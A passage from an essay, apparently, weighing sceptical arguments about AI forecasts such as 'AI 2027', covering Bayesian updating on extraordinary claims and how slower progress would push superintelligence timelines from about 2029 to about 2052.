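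His own doubts begin with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The largest and fastest change in human history is unlikely to happen in the next few years because such changes are so rare. Kokotajlo had already criticized this principle in his interview with Collier, saying that economists who applied it two hundred years ago would have refused to believe in the Industrial Revolution. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Both are right. The principle justifies starting with a low probability, but that probability should still rise with strong evidence. Someone who starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is twenty times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false should move to about 17%.

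Williams thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, and that even the best dispute only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He concludes that sceptics must admit the enthusiasts might be right, and that societies should take this possibility very seriously when making decisions.

A forecast that is right about direction can still be of little use, though. Simon was right in 1965 that machines would take over more and more human work, but anyone who had relied on his date of 1985 would have been decades too early. The sceptics' doubts about speed matter more if they imply a long delay. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if events continued at 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, a delay of at most a year and a half. At a tenth of the speed, superintelligence would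 arrive in about 2052. Someone who expects the shorter delay has nearly as much reason to prepare now as Kokotajlo does, but if superintelligence is not due until 2052, there is time to see which forecasts fail.
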